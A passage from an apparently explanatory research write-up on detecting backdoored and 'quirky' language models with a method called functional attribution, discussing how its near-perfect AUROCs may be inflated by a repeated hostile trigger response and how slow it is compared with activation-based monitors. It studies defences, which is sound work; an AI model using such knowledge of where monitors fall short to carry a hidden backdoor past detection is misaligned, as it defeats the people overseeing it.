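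The near-perfect AUROCs may overstate how well the method finds hidden behaviour. Every anomalous answer was the same short, hostile sentence, and the method measures the loss on the answer, so the unusual text could account for part of the result. Searching for the sentence would detect these backdoors too. The yes-or-no answers of the quirky models are a harder test in this respect, and Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separates the two modes in those models.

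The other limitation is speed. Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor first and sending only suspicious inputs to the slower method. That works for the simple trigger but not for the complex one. If scores follow the even-noise model, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.554 would have to send about 86% of normal inputs to the slower method to catch 90% of the anomalies.
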